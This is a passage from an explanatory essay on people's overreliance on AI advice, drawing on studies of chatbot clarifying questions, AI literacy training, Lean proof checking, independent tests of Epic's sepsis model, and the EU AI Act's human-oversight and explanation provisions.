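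Chatbots increasingly ask users questions before answering, and this seems to have the opposite effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock with installation available within a week. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending an installation date that was too late.

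People who had answered the chatbot's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time on the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including replies that broke a requirement. They were especially likely to miss a mistake on a topic the chatbot had asked about, perhaps because the question made them feel that the chatbot had dealt with it. Their general trust in the chatbot didn't change, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem.

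The mistakes were hard to notice in any case. In a pilot study, only 6 of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, which they could have found by rereading the instructions. Only one spotted a factual error, which people had to open a source to find.

### Warnings, experience and training

The easiest remedy is a warning that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report that ChatGPT's standard warning had no detectable effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. A warning that applies equally to every answer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Such a warning may not protect the company from liability either. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

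Seeing a system make mistakes doesn't necessarily protect people from being persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who had dealt with an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for a helpful one. They had noticed its errors, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time in the final round.

Tully and colleagues left open what teaching people about AI would do, but at least two experiments have randomly assigned people to receive such teaching. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some final-year high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then worked on math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

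Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions overall. The text didn't significantly reduce this share, and it made students ignore more of the right suggestions, so they became warier but no better at judging which suggestions were right. A longer course might still help, because a short text is a weak form of teaching.

An interactive tutorial about the particular model people were going to use had more success in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2022). It reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, in cases where they could outperform the model. People who were bad at the task relied on the model just as much with or without a tutorial. This would make sense if training can help people see when to doubt a model but can't give them a better answer.

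Both experiments gave people an AI's suggestions and measured what they did with them. They don't show whether training changes how often people choose to use AI, which is the question Tully and colleagues' work raises.

Specific information about a system's weaknesses looks more promising than general lessons. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments on three kinds of task in which people who were told where an AI tended to fail got better at spotting its errors and judging when to rely on it. A bird-identification app could list the species it confuses. Users need no expertise to use such a list, but someone has to test the system to write it, and a general-purpose chatbot has far more kinds of failure to list.

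### Proofs that a computer can check

For some tasks, software can check the answers. A proof checker such as Lean can test a model's mathematical proof even if the proof has thousands of lines that nobody has read, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has no items out of order. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

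Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can take an account below zero, and an engineer represents the amounts as natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. The engineer can then correctly prove that the balance minus the withdrawal is never negative, even if the bank's program lets customers withdraw more than they have.

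Someone who understands both banking and Lean therefore has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions added to it. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and one careful reader can do it for everyone who relies on the result. A user without these skills needs only a good reason to believe that a competent person has read the statement.

This doesn't extend to most questions people ask chatbots. A program could check that "avoid ibuprofen" follows from a list of drug interactions and a list of the woman's tablets, but not that the list of interactions is medically correct or that she remembered all her tablets.

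### Independent tests and the Epic sepsis model

Where no program can check an answer, people can still test the system on cases with known outcomes. The results are most useful when the testers have no stake in them. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, an American company that sells medical record software, to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic kept the details of the model secret and reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on the same scale used for the pneumonia models.

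*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. At the alert level studied, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only about 843 of those patients, roughly one in eight, had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, about two-thirds. It also identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

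A doctor using the model could not easily have worked this out from her own patients. She would have seen many false alarms, but she would expect some from any cautious system, and she had no list of the patients it had missed. Even a hospital would need around 340 sepsis cases, or about 5,000 hospital stays at Michigan's rate, to estimate within about 5 percentage points what share of cases a model catches.

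Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company changed the model's definition of sepsis, made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model that uses those orders can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, which doesn't help the doctors.

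In a later study at Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how much this kind of information contributed. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the Epic model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The 87% is accurate, but hospitals buy the model to warn them before a doctor suspects sepsis, when it did little better than chance.

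Independent tests have to measure a model's performance at the moment when people would use its answer, on patients like theirs. Users can benefit from such tests without understanding the model, and even without reading the results if their hospital acts on them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns several of these remedies into legal duties. Article 4, which began to apply in February 2025, required companies that supply or use AI to take measures to give employees and others who operate it on their behalf a sufficient level of AI literacy. The duty did not extend to customers, and the article set no test of whether the training worked. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the duty.

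Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set the share of errors an overseer has to catch. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, very experienced radiologists could override the supposed AI rating, but when it was wrong, they still misjudged more than half of the cases.

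Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation must explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant could learn that the bank relied on a risk score and her recent missed payments. The bank would not have to trace the score through the model's parameters, but the explanation may be enough for her to contest a mistake in her records.

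The original text applied most of the high-risk duties from August 2026, but the EU institutions have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The woman with the sore back would gain little from them anyway, because a general-purpose chatbot answering a question about painkillers isn't usually a high-risk system, and its advice isn't a decision an organisation makes about her. Her main protection under these articles is Article 50, which requires the company to make sure she knows she is dealing with a machine.
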